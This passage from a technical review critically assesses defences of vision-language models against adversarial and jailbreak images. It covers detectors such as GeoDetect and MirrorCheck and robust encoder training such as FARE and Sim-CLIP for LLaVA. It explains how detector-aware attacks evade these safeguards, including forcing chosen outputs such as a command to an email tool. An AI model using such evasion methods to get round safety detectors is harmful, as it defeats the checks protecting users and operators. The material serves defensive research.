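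If the operator reversed the rule and flagged the images with the most ordinary scores, the detector would have an AUC of about 68 against the adapted images but would miss almost every plain attack. Flagging both extremes wouldn't solve the problem either, because the attacker could then aim for the middle of the range.

The low figure also suggests that the logistic regression combining LID scores from several layers was trained on plain attacks. If it had been trained on the adapted ones, it would probably have reversed the score itself. An operator's detector would similarly not have been trained on a new attack when it first appeared.

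On COCO, the same detector on the same model kept an AUC of 83.82. Chance can't explain the gap, because even with about 200 clean and 200 attacked images in the Flickr30k test, sampling error would typically move the AUC by only about three points. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues don't explain the difference, so an operator couldn't tell in advance whether the detector's AUC on a new collection of images would be closer to its COCO result or its Flickr30k result.

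The table does not support Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' conclusion that GeoDetect "continues to reliably distinguish adversarial from clean samples across all models". The conclusion is fair for LID on COCO, where the AUC stayed above 83, though even there a detector may raise too many false alarms when attacks are rare. It is wrong for the nearest-neighbour score and for LID on one of the two CLIP models.

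### How strong was the attack?

A well-run adaptive attack should never be easier to detect than a plain one, because the attacker can always fall back on the plain attack. Yet in 8 of the 40 comparisons that Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report, AUC went up when the attacker knew about the detector. Most of these were attacks on the fused embedding of ALBEF or TCL. For example, LID's AUC on TCL rose from 83.95 to 94.64 on COCO. Part of the increase may come from a change in the detector, which used 32 reference images for ALBEF and TCL in the adaptive test and 64 in the plain one. An aware attacker could still use the plain attack and keep the AUC at 83.95, so 94.64 overstates how well LID resists such an attacker.

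Some choices in the test also made the attacker's job harder. The attacker computed distances to one batch of clean images, and the detector used a different batch. This is realistic if the operator picks the reference images in secret, and it avoids rewarding an attack that works only on one batch. But the attacker could look for an image that scores well on many batches. For CLIP, the attacker also apparently lowered an LID score based on 20 neighbours, while the detector used a score based on 100.

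The fixed weight of 0.1 is another limitation. If the weight is too low, the attack mostly ignores the detector, and if it is too high, the image evades the detector but no longer misleads the model. The best value probably differs between models and scores, so a thorough test would try several. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also ran a second attack, which alternates between misleading the model and evading the detector, and they say that GeoDetect remained robust to it. The method comes from Bryniarski and colleagues' *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2022), which reported complete evasion of four earlier detectors. The simpler attack had already lowered LID's AUC to 31.56, so a better result against the second one would not make the detector safe.

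A low AUC could exaggerate the danger, because AUC covers every altered image, including any that no longer mislead the model. This would happen if evading the detector forced the attacker to disturb the embedding much less. The most informative measure would be the share of images that both mislead the model and pass the detector at a threshold the operator could tolerate.

### Response profiles

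Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran detector-aware versions of three attacks against their response profile, which summarises an image's similarity to 70 general prompts. They generated separate adversarial images for each detector they compared. The table shows AUC. The results for detector-unaware attacks come from a separate experiment with the same type of encoder, ViT-B/16, so each drop in AUC is approximate. The last column shows the best of the four distance scores that GeoDetect also uses.

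| Dataset and attack | Profile, unaware attacker | Profile, aware attacker | Best distance score, aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 98.87 | 82.4 | 74.1 |
| CIFAR-10, C&W | 99.59 | 78.6 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Flow | 99.91 | 76.9 | 65.1 |
| STL-10, PGD | 98.02 | 86.0 | 78.4 |
| STL-10, C&W | 98.23 | 81.4 | 76.2 |
| STL-10, Flow | 99.48 | 84.1 | 71.1 |

The profile lost between 12 and 23 points but stayed ahead of the distance scores on all six tests. It may be harder to beat because an attacker has to control more quantities at once to evade it. But the profile also involves more steps, including blurred and shifted copies of the image, which may have made it harder to compute how to change the image to evade detection. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't describe how they built the detector's score into the attack or how much weight they gave it. Since each figure is only an upper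 bound, a stronger attack could change the order.

Such rankings can vary so much that an operator could easily choose a different detector depending on which paper they read. LID was generally the stronger of the two scores in GeoDetect's adaptive tests but the weakest of the four distance scores here, with an average AUC of 65.6 on CIFAR-10 and 64.8 on STL-10. The two teams used different datasets and attacks, and perhaps different versions of LID.

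### MirrorCheck

MirrorCheck uses an image generator to make a picture from the model's caption, then compares that picture with the input image. Fares and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows about the check has contradictory goals, because the caption has to be wrong while the picture made from it has to match the input.

An attack can fool the model and evade MirrorCheck at the same time because MirrorCheck compares the pictures' embeddings. If an attack gives a photograph of a train the embedding of a birthday cake, an encoder with the same weakness will give the photograph an embedding similar to that of a generated picture of a cake, even though a person would see that the two pictures don't match.

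Something similar happened even when the attacker didn't know about MirrorCheck. Fares and colleagues tested a fixed version of the detector, using five CLIP encoders, on the model UniDiffuser. With one encoder, ViT-B/32, the average similarity between images and their drawings was higher for attacked images (0.807) than for clean ones (0.750). Detection accuracy was 36.6% with that encoder, worse than guessing, and between 87% and 92% with each of the other four. The attack had presumably used ViT-B/32 or a closely related encoder.

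Fares and colleagues' remedy is the random version of MirrorCheck, which also adds a little noise to the encoders' weights. Their main adaptive test gives the attacker full access to the model and the detector, including all ten encoders the operator might pick. The attacker can't trace gradients through a caption because it consists of separate words, so Fares and colleagues trained a small network to approximate the step from the captioning model to the image generator. The attack also averaged over the detector's random choices.

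The detector's accuracy was close to 95% with three encoders and little or moderate noise, and above 98% with seven or more encoders. These are the best results against adaptive attacks of any detector covered here, but they come from only ten image-target pairs, averaged over three runs. A detector that missed a quarter of such attacks would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten. The attack also ran for only 100 steps, using a network that approximates part of the real system. A poor approximation would steer the attack in the wrong direction and make the detector look stronger than it is.

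A second adaptive test, with a different objective, gave much lower figures. In this test, the operator used one to five known CLIP encoders, and Fares and colleagues varied how many of them the attacker had. The table shows the detector's accuracy when the attacker had all of them.

| Encoders used | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 70% |
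| 3 | 65% | 75% |
| 4 | 65% | 75% |
| 5 | 75% | 85% |

Fares and colleagues describe accuracy under these conditions as high, but with one encoder the detector was no better than guessing, assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked images. All the figures are multiples of 5%, which suggests that this test was very small too. Accuracy was often higher when the attacker lacked one of the encoders, reaching 90% with a single encoder that the attacker didn't have. This is good evidence that keeping encoders secret helps, as long as they stay secret.

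### Detectors without a comparable test

Zhong and colleagues report no adaptive test of DE-FIVE, which combines pixel statistics with how an embedding shifts when most of the image is hidden. An attacker with the vision encoder could compute both parts. The attacker might not know the operator's 32 reference attacks but could probably make similar ones, because DE-FIVE relies on malicious images having something in common. Its AUC of about 95 therefore applies only to attackers who don't try to evade it.

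The main experiments in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* test the detector on unfamiliar types of attack. This is useful evidence about attacks the operator hasn't anticipated, but it doesn't replace an adaptive test, because none of those attacks were designed to move the hidden state closer to harmless examples than to malicious ones. An attacker who knew about the detector would try to do that. The paper acknowledges that attackers could study the method and devise ways around it.

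NEARSIDE's published detection rates have the same limitation. Huang and colleagues made the images in its RADAR dataset by optimising them only to elicit harmful answers. NEARSIDE's score is the hidden state's position along a single direction, so an attacker with the model's weights and that direction could easily compute the score and its gradient. The RADAR results don't show whether the attacker could keep that score low and still get a harmful answer.

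### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Theory also gives reason to doubt claims of near-perfect detection. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022), Tramèr proved that a robust detector can be used to build a robust classifier, though the classifier withstands perturbations only half as large as the detector does and may be far too slow to run.

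Suppose an operator has a classifier and a detector that work together. For a given clean photograph, they succeed at distance ε if two conditions hold:

- The detector accepts the clean photograph, and the classifier labels it correctly.
- For every altered version within ε of the photograph, either the detector flags it or the classifier still labels it correctly.

The new classifier receives an image that an attacker may have changed by up to ε/2. If the detector accepts the image, the new classifier returns the old classifier's label. Otherwise, it searches the images within ε/2 of the one it received until it finds one that the detector accepts, and returns the old classifier's label for that image.

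This always gives the right label for such a photograph. The search always finds an image, because the detector accepts the clean photograph, which is within ε/2 of the attacked one. If the search finds a different image first, that image is also within ε/2 of the attacked one, so it is within ε of the clean photograph. By the second condition, its label is correct if the detector accepts it.

With ε = 8/255, for example, an attacker might raise a red value from 120 to 124. The search covers values from 120 to 128, all within 8 of the original. Nobody could actually run the search, because the number of images it might have to check has 323,000 digits. But the search needs no new training data, so a robust detector would already contain the information required for robust classification.

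The proof gives a quick way to check whether a detector's reported rates could plausibly hold against every attack. GeoDetect's nearest-neighbour score caught 95% of attacks made without knowledge of the detector at 8/255 on ImageNet, with false alarms on 1.62% of clean images. Suppose a detector kept those rates against every possible attack, and the operator paired it with the version of CLIP that labels 76.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Subtracting the missed attacks and the false alarms from 76.2% leaves at least 69.6% of photographs for which both conditions hold, so the slow classifier would have at least that accuracy under any attack at 4/255.

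*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li, Zhu and Xie, 2024) reported about 71% at that budget, one of the highest figures published, but this required a very large model and adversarial training on web-scale data. It would be surprising if CLIP, which had no adversarial training, could nearly match this by using a few distances to clean images. With a more accurate ordinary classifier, such as one that labels 88% of clean images correctly, the same detection rates would imply about 81%, well above the published 71%. When Tramèr applied this kind of check to more than a dozen published detectors, most of their claims implied classifiers far more robust than any known.

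The check doesn't prove that such a detector can't exist, because the records it uses come from classifiers that are fast enough to run, and a slow one might do better. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε, again with no guarantee that the detector is fast enough to use. Progress on robust classifiers would therefore be a reason to expect better detectors.

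The result also applies only to claims about every attack within a fixed distance, so a claim to catch 95% of ordinary PGD images implies nothing about a robust classifier. The argument assumes that each image has a correct label that stays the same under every perturbation within the budget. This assumption fits ImageNet better than an open-ended conversation, and the argument is of little use for jailbreak images with no limit on the perturbation.

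### Attackers with limited access

A detector that an expert can evade may still be worth running. Many attackers will reuse published images or software without adapting them, so results against unaware attackers are still relevant. Evading a detector can also make an attack less effective. Fares and colleagues found that captions from their adaptive attacks resembled the attacker's target less than captions from ordinary attacks did. Their adaptive attacks also take more computation, since every step involves an image generator and several encoders.

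The operator of a commercial model can keep the detector's details secret, but hiding some details helps more than hiding others. In GeoDetect's adaptive test, an attacker who knew the encoder and the general method, but did not have the operator's reference images, still lowered the nearest-neighbour AUC from 100 to 61.16. MirrorCheck's results suggest that hiding the encoder should help more, but an attacker might guess it because many multimodal models use CLIP or a close variant.

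A detector can also limit an attacker's trial and error if the operator suspends accounts after an alarm. If it catches 60% of adapted images and each attempt is independent, an attacker has only a 6.4% chance of getting three past it in a row. This works best against users who upload jailbreak images themselves. It is much less effective against someone who plants a doctored picture on a website, because that attacker can practise on a private copy of an open model, and any alarm would flag an innocent user's account.

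## How is a vision encoder trained to resist adversarial images?

Small pixel changes barely move a robust encoder's embeddings, so if an attacker alters a photograph of a train, the language model should still receive an embedding that represents a train. This makes it unnecessary to decide whether each image is adversarial. A detector has to make that decision, and an attacker who can calculate the detector's score can often evade it.

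Developers usually train a vision encoder to resist adversarial images through adversarial training, in which they attack the network throughout training and adjust its weights to withstand each attack. The best-known robust encoders for multimodal language models date from 2022 to 2024. Researchers have since used stronger attacks to lower some of these encoders' scores and have built more robust encoders by training at larger scale, so the results below are a starting point.

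### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on the training images. Mądry and colleagues looked instead for weights that make it small on the worst altered version of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, z, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a training image with label $y$, $z$ for an altered version of $x$ within the perturbation budget, and $L$ for the loss. The attacker looks for the $z$ that maximizes the loss, and the developer looks for the weights that minimize that maximum. If the maximum loss were close to zero for an image, no attack within the budget could succeed on it.

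In practice, developers can't compute the maximum exactly, so they run PGD, which finds a high-loss version of the image but not necessarily the worst one. A low training loss can therefore mean either that the network is robust or that the training attack was too weak.

Adversarial training changes which features a network relies on. In a simplified example, a network tells cats from dogs by two pixel values. The first differs by 40 brightness steps between the two animals, and the second by only 2. Ordinary training may use both. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 can shift each value by up to four steps, which is enough to reverse the second difference but not the first. Adversarial training therefore teaches the network to rely on the first value and disregard the second. The network also loses whatever the second value contributed on clean images, which is one reason robust encoders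 tend to perform worse on them.

Even on the simple images of CIFAR-10, the best network Mądry and colleagues trained with this method was only 46% accurate against their strongest attacks. They also found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify clean images.

### One batch, step by step

Schlarmann and colleagues trained their encoders on batches of 128 ImageNet photographs. With a budget of 4/255, one batch goes through these steps:

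1. The current encoder computes an embedding for each image, and the software calculates the loss.
2. PGD takes ten steps of 1/255 each to raise the loss, while the weights stay fixed. The result is 128 adversarial images made for this exact version of the encoder.
3. The software calculates the loss on the adversarial images and its gradient with respect to the weights. The optimiser then changes the weights slightly to lower the loss.

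The encoder changes slightly after each batch of photographs, so the developers run PGD again on the updated encoder to make adversarial images from the next batch. If they had prepared all the adversarial images in advance, the encoder could have learned to resist those particular patterns and remained vulnerable to new ones.

Most of the computation goes into the attack. Each of the ten PGD steps needs a forward and backward pass through the encoder, as does the weight update, so a batch takes about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training. The total is still small because Schlarmann and colleagues start from the trained CLIP encoder and go through ImageNet only twice. They estimate that this takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally. A rough count gives a similar figure, since two passes over 1.28 million images, with eleven encoder runs per image,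 make 28 million runs, compared with 12.8 billion for CLIP's 32 passes over 400 million images.

### TeCoA: training against class names

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced the first adversarial fine-tuning method for CLIP. Their method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), trains the image encoder to keep each attacked image close to the sentence for its correct class. The loss is

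$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{\exp(s_y/\tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(s_k/\tau)}$$

where $s_k$ is the cosine similarity between the attacked image and the sentence for class $k$, and $y$ is the correct class. This is CLIP's own image loss, with the thousand ImageNet class names in place of the other captions in the batch. (Schlarmann and colleagues print it without the scaling factor $\tau$, but training presumably includes one. Without it, even a similarity of 1 to the right class and −1 to the other 999 would give the right class a share of only 0.7%.)

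Suppose there are only two classes, "train" and "bus", and $\tau$ is 0.01. A clean photograph of a train has a similarity of 0.30 to "train" and 0.25 to "bus", so the loss is 0.007. If the attack swaps the two similarities, the loss rises to 5.0. The weight update then moves the attacked image's embedding back towards "train" and away from "bus".

Mao and colleagues report that their approach improved robustness over the original CLIP by more than 31 points on average, across ImageNet and 15 datasets that the encoder had not trained on. Their published encoder is small (ViT-B/32) and was trained against perturbations of up to 1/255. When Schlarmann and colleagues tested it on 13 datasets it had not trained on, its average accuracy was 38.2% under attack at 1/255 and 9.8% at 4/255.

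TeCoA has two flaws if the encoder will be used with a language model. The first is that its loss compares images only with ImageNet's class names, so training can distort details that don't help tell those classes apart, such as the ones that distinguish one car model from another. Schlarmann and colleagues trained a TeCoA version of ViT-L/14, the larger encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses, with a budget of 2/255. Its accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs rose from 74.9% to 80.2%, but its accuracy on car models fell from 77.9% to 50.1%.

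The attacks that TeCoA trains against have a similar bias. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) found that these attacks reduced the average similarity between ImageNet photographs and their class names from 0.285 to 0.120, but reduced the similarity to detailed captions only from 0.313 to 0.203. TeCoA therefore trains the encoder less against attacks on the rest of the scene, which a language model may also have to describe.

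The other flaw is that cosine similarity ignores an embedding's length. In the earlier two-number example, the encoder placed a cat photograph at (0.6, 0.8). If training moved it to (1.2, 1.6), every similarity would stay the same, and so would TeCoA's loss. But LLaVA's projection network uses the encoder's vectors at their actual length, so doubling their length would change what the language model receives. Schlarmann and colleagues note that retraining the projection network could fix this second flaw, but they see no easy solution to the first.

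### FARE: staying close to the original embedding

Schlarmann and colleagues avoid both flaws by leaving text out of the training. Their method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), has this loss for each image:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the encoder being trained and $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is a frozen copy of the original CLIP encoder. The attack searches for the altered image whose embedding under $\phi$ is furthest from the clean image's embedding under $\phi_{\text{orig}}$, and training then reduces that distance.

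When the loss is small, the new encoder maps both the attacked image and the clean image close to CLIP's original embedding of the clean image. The loss covers the clean image too because that image also lies within the perturbation budget. If the loss fell to zero, the new encoder would reproduce CLIP's original clean embeddings exactly, with or without an attack. An operator could then replace the encoder in LLaVA without changing the projection network or the language model. In practice the loss doesn't reach zero, so the match is only approximate.

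The squared distance also depends on the embedding's length. Turning the cat's embedding from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), which makes CLIP label the image "dog", gives a loss of 0.08. Doubling the embedding's length gives a loss of 1.00 but would not change TeCoA's loss.

FARE needs no labels, so developers could use it with any collection of images. Schlarmann and colleagues used ImageNet to keep the comparison with TeCoA fair. At the beginning of training, PGD has to start from a slightly altered copy of the clean image. The two encoders are still identical at that point, so for the clean image itself the distance and its gradient are both zero, and PGD has no direction in which to change the image.

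The table shows how far the trained encoders' embeddings lie from CLIP's original clean ones, as the average squared distance over 500 ImageNet photographs.

| Encoder | Clean images | Images attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

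TeCoA's embeddings are far from CLIP's original embeddings even before an attack, and the attack adds relatively little to that distance. A language model trained on CLIP's embeddings therefore receives unfamiliar input from TeCoA even when the image is clean. Training FARE at 4/255 instead of 2/255 moves clean embeddings a little further from the originals but keeps attacked embeddings closer to them.

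These distances describe the single vector that summarises the image. FARE's training loss also uses only that vector, but LLaVA reads the patch vectors. Schlarmann and colleagues found that including all the vectors in the loss took more memory and computation without improving the results. Attacks that try to change LLaVA's answers are a better test of whether the patch vectors are protected too.

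### What the theorem guarantees

Schlarmann and colleagues prove that an encoder which stays close to the original embeddings also roughly preserves their similarity to any text. Let $u$ be the original embedding of an image, $v$ the new one, and $t$ the embedding of a text. Then

$$|\cos(v,t) - \cos(u,t)| \le \min\left(\frac{2}{\|u\|}, \frac{2}{\|v\|}\right)\|v-u\|$$

If both embeddings have length 10 and are 1 unit apart, the similarity to any text changes by at most 2/10 × 1 = 0.2.

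The bound comes from scaling $u$, $v$ and $t$ to length 1. The cosine similarities are then dot products with $t$, so they can't differ by more than the distance between the scaled $u$ and $v$. In the example, this limit is 1/10 = 0.1 when $u$ and $v$ have equal lengths. The theorem allows twice as much because their lengths may differ, and adjusting for this can add up to the same amount again.

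Even so, the guarantee is weak by CLIP's standards. Waseda and colleagues measured an average similarity of only 0.285 between a photograph and its correct class name, and TeCoA's attack lowered it by 0.165, so a limit of 0.2 would still allow a drop that large. The measured distances are also much greater than 1. For FARE trained at 4/255, the average squared distance of 47.6 on clean images corresponds to a distance of about 6.9, and the embeddings would need a length of 69 for the theorem to limit the change in similarity to 0.2. The theorem gives a good reason to minimise the distance, but experiments have to show whether FARE minimises it enough.

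### LLaVA-1.5 with a robust encoder

Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 and repeated the attack that makes correct captions and answers unlikely. The table shows the scores under attack at 4/255, with captions measured by CIDEr and answers by percentage accuracy.

| Task | Original CLIP | TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | FARE, trained at 2/255 | TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | FARE, trained at 4/255 |
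|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 3.1 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 35.3 | 40.9 |
| Flickr30k captions | 1.0 | 15.3 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 22.8 |
| VQAv2 questions | 0.0 | 21.8 | 23.0 | 31.7 | 30.5 |
| TextVQA questions | 0.0 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 10.9 |

Adversarial training greatly improves on the original encoder's scores under attack, but the scores are still poor. The best COCO result under attack, 40.9, is about a third of the 115.5 that LLaVA-1.5 reaches on clean images with its original encoder. Under attack, using adversarial training matters more than choosing between TeCoA and FARE. FARE's advantage is bigger on clean images, where the version trained at 4/255 scores 102.4 on COCO, compared with 88.3 for TeCoA trained at the same strength.

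The robust encoders did much better when the attacker tried to force a particular sentence. With the original encoder, 10,000 attack steps made the model produce the attacker's exact text in all 150 trials at attack budgets of both 2/255 and 4/255. With FARE or TeCoA trained at 4/255, no attack succeeded at either budget. With the encoders trained at 2/255, attacks at a budget of 4/255 succeeded in 3 of 150 trials for FARE and 5 for TeCoA.

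An encoder can block every attempt to force a chosen sentence and still have a COCO score of 40.9, because spoiling a caption is far easier. Almost any large enough shift of the embeddings will spoil a caption, whereas forcing a sentence requires shifts that make each of its words likely in turn. In one trial, the attacker tried to make LLaVA respond to a photograph of a yellow train with advice to sell one's stocks. With a FARE encoder, LLaVA still described a yellow train. With a TeCoA encoder, it described a yellow bus at a gas station, which was wrong but was not the advice the attacker wanted.

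A result of zero in 150 also leaves some uncertainty. If the attack really worked 2% of the time, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no successes.

### Why the number of attack steps matters

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the tester stopped too early. Schlarmann and colleagues repeated the forced-sentence test on the undefended LLaVA with 500 steps instead of 10,000. At 2/255, the success rate dropped from 100% to 59.3%. The shorter attack forced an insult in all 25 trials but a command to an email tool in only 7. Someone who ran only the shorter test would wrongly conclude that ordinary CLIP resists about 40% of these attacks.

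The small budget slows the search. At 4/255, 500 steps were enough to force every sentence. At 2/255, fewer images within the budget produce the exact text, so PGD-type attacks need more steps to find one. A robust encoder has a similar effect because each change to the pixels moves the embeddings less. An attack long enough to break the original model may therefore be too short to test the defended one fairly. No attack on FARE succeeded within 10,000 steps, which is good evidence of robustness, but a longer or better-designed attack could still succeed.

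The attack's design matters too. Schlarmann and colleagues compared an older attack of their own with the one behind the results above. The newer attack first runs 100 quick steps, in low-precision arithmetic, against each of the five human captions of an image. Once an image's score has collapsed, the attack leaves it alone and saves the slower, more precise calculations for the images that are still holding out. On 200 COCO images at 4/255, OpenFlamingo had these scores:

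| Encoder | Older attack | Newer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 55.6 | 21.7 |

Both attacks lead to the same conclusion about the model with its original encoder, but the older one makes the model with FARE look more than twice as robust as it is. The newer attack was also faster, averaging 40 minutes rather than just over five hours, so a test that runs longer isn't necessarily more demanding.

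### Images crafted on another model

A robust encoder also helps against transfer attacks. Adversarial images made against OpenFlamingo had cut LLaVA-1.5's COCO score to 25.5. On the same images, the model scored 108.8 with FARE trained at 4/255 and 115.9 with FARE trained at 2/255. The attack did no measurable harm in either case. Both scores are slightly above the model's results on clean images with the same encoders, probably because the clean test used every available image and the transfer test used only 500.

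But all these images were made using models with the original CLIP encoder, so the test covers an attacker who doesn't know that the operator has replaced it. Schlarmann and colleagues have published FARE's weights, so an attacker who suspected its use could craft images on another model with the same encoder, though they didn't test this. Those images would probably transfer better, since the original attacks transferred so well because the models shared an encoder. However, LLaVA with FARE still scored 40.9 even when attacked directly.

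### Sim-CLIP: comparing directions instead of distances

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, kept FARE's general approach but changed the loss. The same encoder processes the clean image and the attacked one, an arrangement known as Siamese, and training brings the two embeddings into line. If $c$ is the clean embedding and $p$ the attacked one, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\cos(p, \mathrm{sg}(c)) + \cos(c, \mathrm{sg}(p))\right]$$

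where sg means "stop-gradient". It tells the software to treat that embedding as a constant when it works out how to change the weights.

The stop-gradient is meant to prevent collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same embedding. In Sim-CLIP, both embeddings come from the encoder being trained, so a collapsed encoder would make every cosine equal to 1 and reach the lowest possible loss, but it would be useless. Under FARE, a collapsed encoder would have a large loss, because the targets come from the frozen original encoder and differ from image to image.

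However, the stop-gradient can't prevent collapse in the loss as printed. With the plain loss $-\cos(p, c)$, the gradient with respect to the weights has two parts, one through $p$ and one through $c$. The first term of Sim-CLIP's loss keeps only the part through $p$, and the second keeps only the part through $c$. Adding them and halving gives half the plain gradient, so the weights would move in the same direction as without any stop-gradient. Hossain and Imteaj used the AdamW optimiser, which adjusts for the size of gradients, so the halving would have little effect. Sim-CLIP more likely avoided collapse because training started from a working encoder and went through ImageNet only twice, at a low learning rate.

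Hossain and Imteaj's case against FARE's squared distance is also doubtful. FARE measures distances between embeddings and never compares pixels, which undercuts their claim that it favours pixel-level similarity over meaning. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is exactly 2 − 2 cos, so it carries the same information as cosine similarity. Their other objection, that distances become uninformative in spaces with many dimensions, would then apply equally to both measures. For example, the cat's embeddings at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.96 and a squared distance of 0.08. Sim-CLIP really differs from FARE in leaving the embedding's length free, a flaw that FARE was designed to remove, and in no longer tying the embedding to CLIP's original position.

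Sim-CLIP nevertheless performed better in Hossain and Imteaj's tests. The table shows their COCO scores for LLaVA-1.5 at 4/255 alongside those from the FARE experiments. All the robust encoders were trained at 4/255.

| Encoder | Schlarmann and colleagues | Hossain and Imteaj |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 3.1 | 13.5 |
| TeCoA | 35.3 | 75.6 |
| FARE | 40.9 | 83.5 |
| Sim-CLIP | not tested | 90.3 |

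FARE scores 83.5 in the second set of tests, so its 40.9 in the first set is not comparable with Sim-CLIP's 90.3. The second set most likely used a weaker attack. On OpenFlamingo, Hossain and Imteaj report 67.9 for FARE at 2/255 and 56.1 at 4/255. These scores are close to the 67.9 and 55.6 from Schlarmann and colleagues' older attack, and well above the 30.4 and 21.7 from their newer one. Sim-CLIP's lead of about seven points over FARE may therefore reflect how the two encoders respond to an attack that finds only some of their weaknesses.

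Other results suggest that Sim-CLIP's gain over FARE is smaller. In zero-shot classification under attack, Sim-CLIP scored only about half a point higher on average over six datasets. FARE's scores in this test nearly match those that Schlarmann and colleagues published, so the attacks were probably about as strong as theirs. When the encoders were trained at 4/255, none of 100 attempts to force the model to output a chosen sentence succeeded against either one. When they were trained at 2/255, one attempt succeeded against Sim-CLIP and three against FARE, a difference that could easily be chance.

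### Bringing text back into the training

Waseda and colleagues agree that class names are too narrow a guide but argue that FARE goes too far by using no text at all. They used a multimodal model to write a caption of about 50 words for each ImageNet photograph. They added a second term to FARE's loss that rewards the encoder for matching each attacked image to its own caption rather than to the others in the batch.

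Under attack at 4/255, the ViT-B/16 encoder averaged 25.8% accuracy on 16 datasets when trained with captions, compared with 22.4% with FARE and 23.3% with class names in place of captions. Removing the adjectives and adverbs from the captions lowered accuracy to 24.3%, which suggests that descriptions of colour, shape and size help the encoder recognise objects it wasn't trained on.

For ViT-L/14, the encoder size that LLaVA-1.5 uses, the caption method falls behind FARE only because of one dataset, which consists of medical tissue images in two classes. Under attack, the caption method averages 24.7% over all 12 datasets and FARE 25.5%. Without the tissue dataset, the caption method leads by 24.3% to 23.5%. FARE scores 48.0% on the tissue images with or without an attack. This would happen if its encoder led to the same answer for every image, in which case no attack could lower the score.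 The caption method scores 60.7% on the clean tissue images and 28.4% on the attacked ones.

Researchers have continued to develop methods that stay closer to TeCoA. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, report that two such methods, TGA-ZSR and Comp-TGA, improved robust accuracy over earlier techniques by 9.58% and 11.95% across 16 datasets. Waseda and colleagues had tested TGA-ZSR against AutoAttack at 4/255, where it averaged 10.3%, compared with 21.8% for TeCoA. The ranking of these methods evidently depends on test conditions such as the perturbation budget and the strength of the attack.

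## How much more robustness comes from training at larger scale?

FARE keeps a robust encoder's embeddings close to those of the original CLIP, so an operator can put it into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model. Malik and colleagues argue that this constraint limits how robust the encoder can become. They recommend choosing an encoder that has had far more adversarial training, even if its embeddings are very different from CLIP's, and retraining the language model to use it. Their 2026 results support this recommendation well, but are weaker evidence that staying close to CLIP is what limits robustness.

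Most of the encoders they favour come from the AdvXL family, which Wang, Li, Zhu and Xie built for image classification in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. Training began with image-text pairs from the web. At each step, an attack altered the images, and the encoder learned to match the altered images with their texts. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G then had a second round of adversarial training on ImageNet, but AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H did not. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, so it is the fairest comparison with FARE.

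### Testing an encoder before retraining

Retraining LLaVA around every candidate would be expensive, so Malik and colleagues first ran a cheaper test. They looked for a single matrix $W$ that translates a robust encoder's embeddings into CLIP's, by minimising

$$1 - \cos(\phi_c(x), W\phi_r(x))$$

where $\phi_c$ is CLIP's encoder and $\phi_r$ is the robust one. (Their appendix gives a squared distance instead.) They then used CLIP's sentences for each class to classify the translated embeddings, under a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255.

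A matrix can rotate or stretch an embedding and mix its numbers, but it can't restore a distinction that the encoder has lost. If a robust encoder places cats at (1, 0) and dogs at (0, 1), while CLIP does the reverse, a matrix that swaps the two numbers fixes the mismatch. But if the robust encoder places both animals at (1, 0), no matrix can separate them. The test therefore measures how much of what CLIP distinguishes can be recovered from the robust embeddings with a matrix.

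AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G did well on a range of datasets, while encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet alone did much worse. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) had found the same in *Robust-LLaVA* with an earlier version of the test. In that version, the two smaller ImageNet encoders stayed below 60% accuracy under attack on every dataset.

There is little evidence that this test predicts success in LLaVA. Only three of the encoders with published test results were also used in LLaVA: AdvXL-H, AdvXL-G and a small ImageNet encoder, ViT-B/16. The test correctly ranked ViT-B/16 last, but that was easy to predict because it is much smaller than the other two and was trained on far less data. The published results don't include AdvXLCLIP-L, which did better in LLaVA than all three.

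### LLaVA with a large-scale encoder

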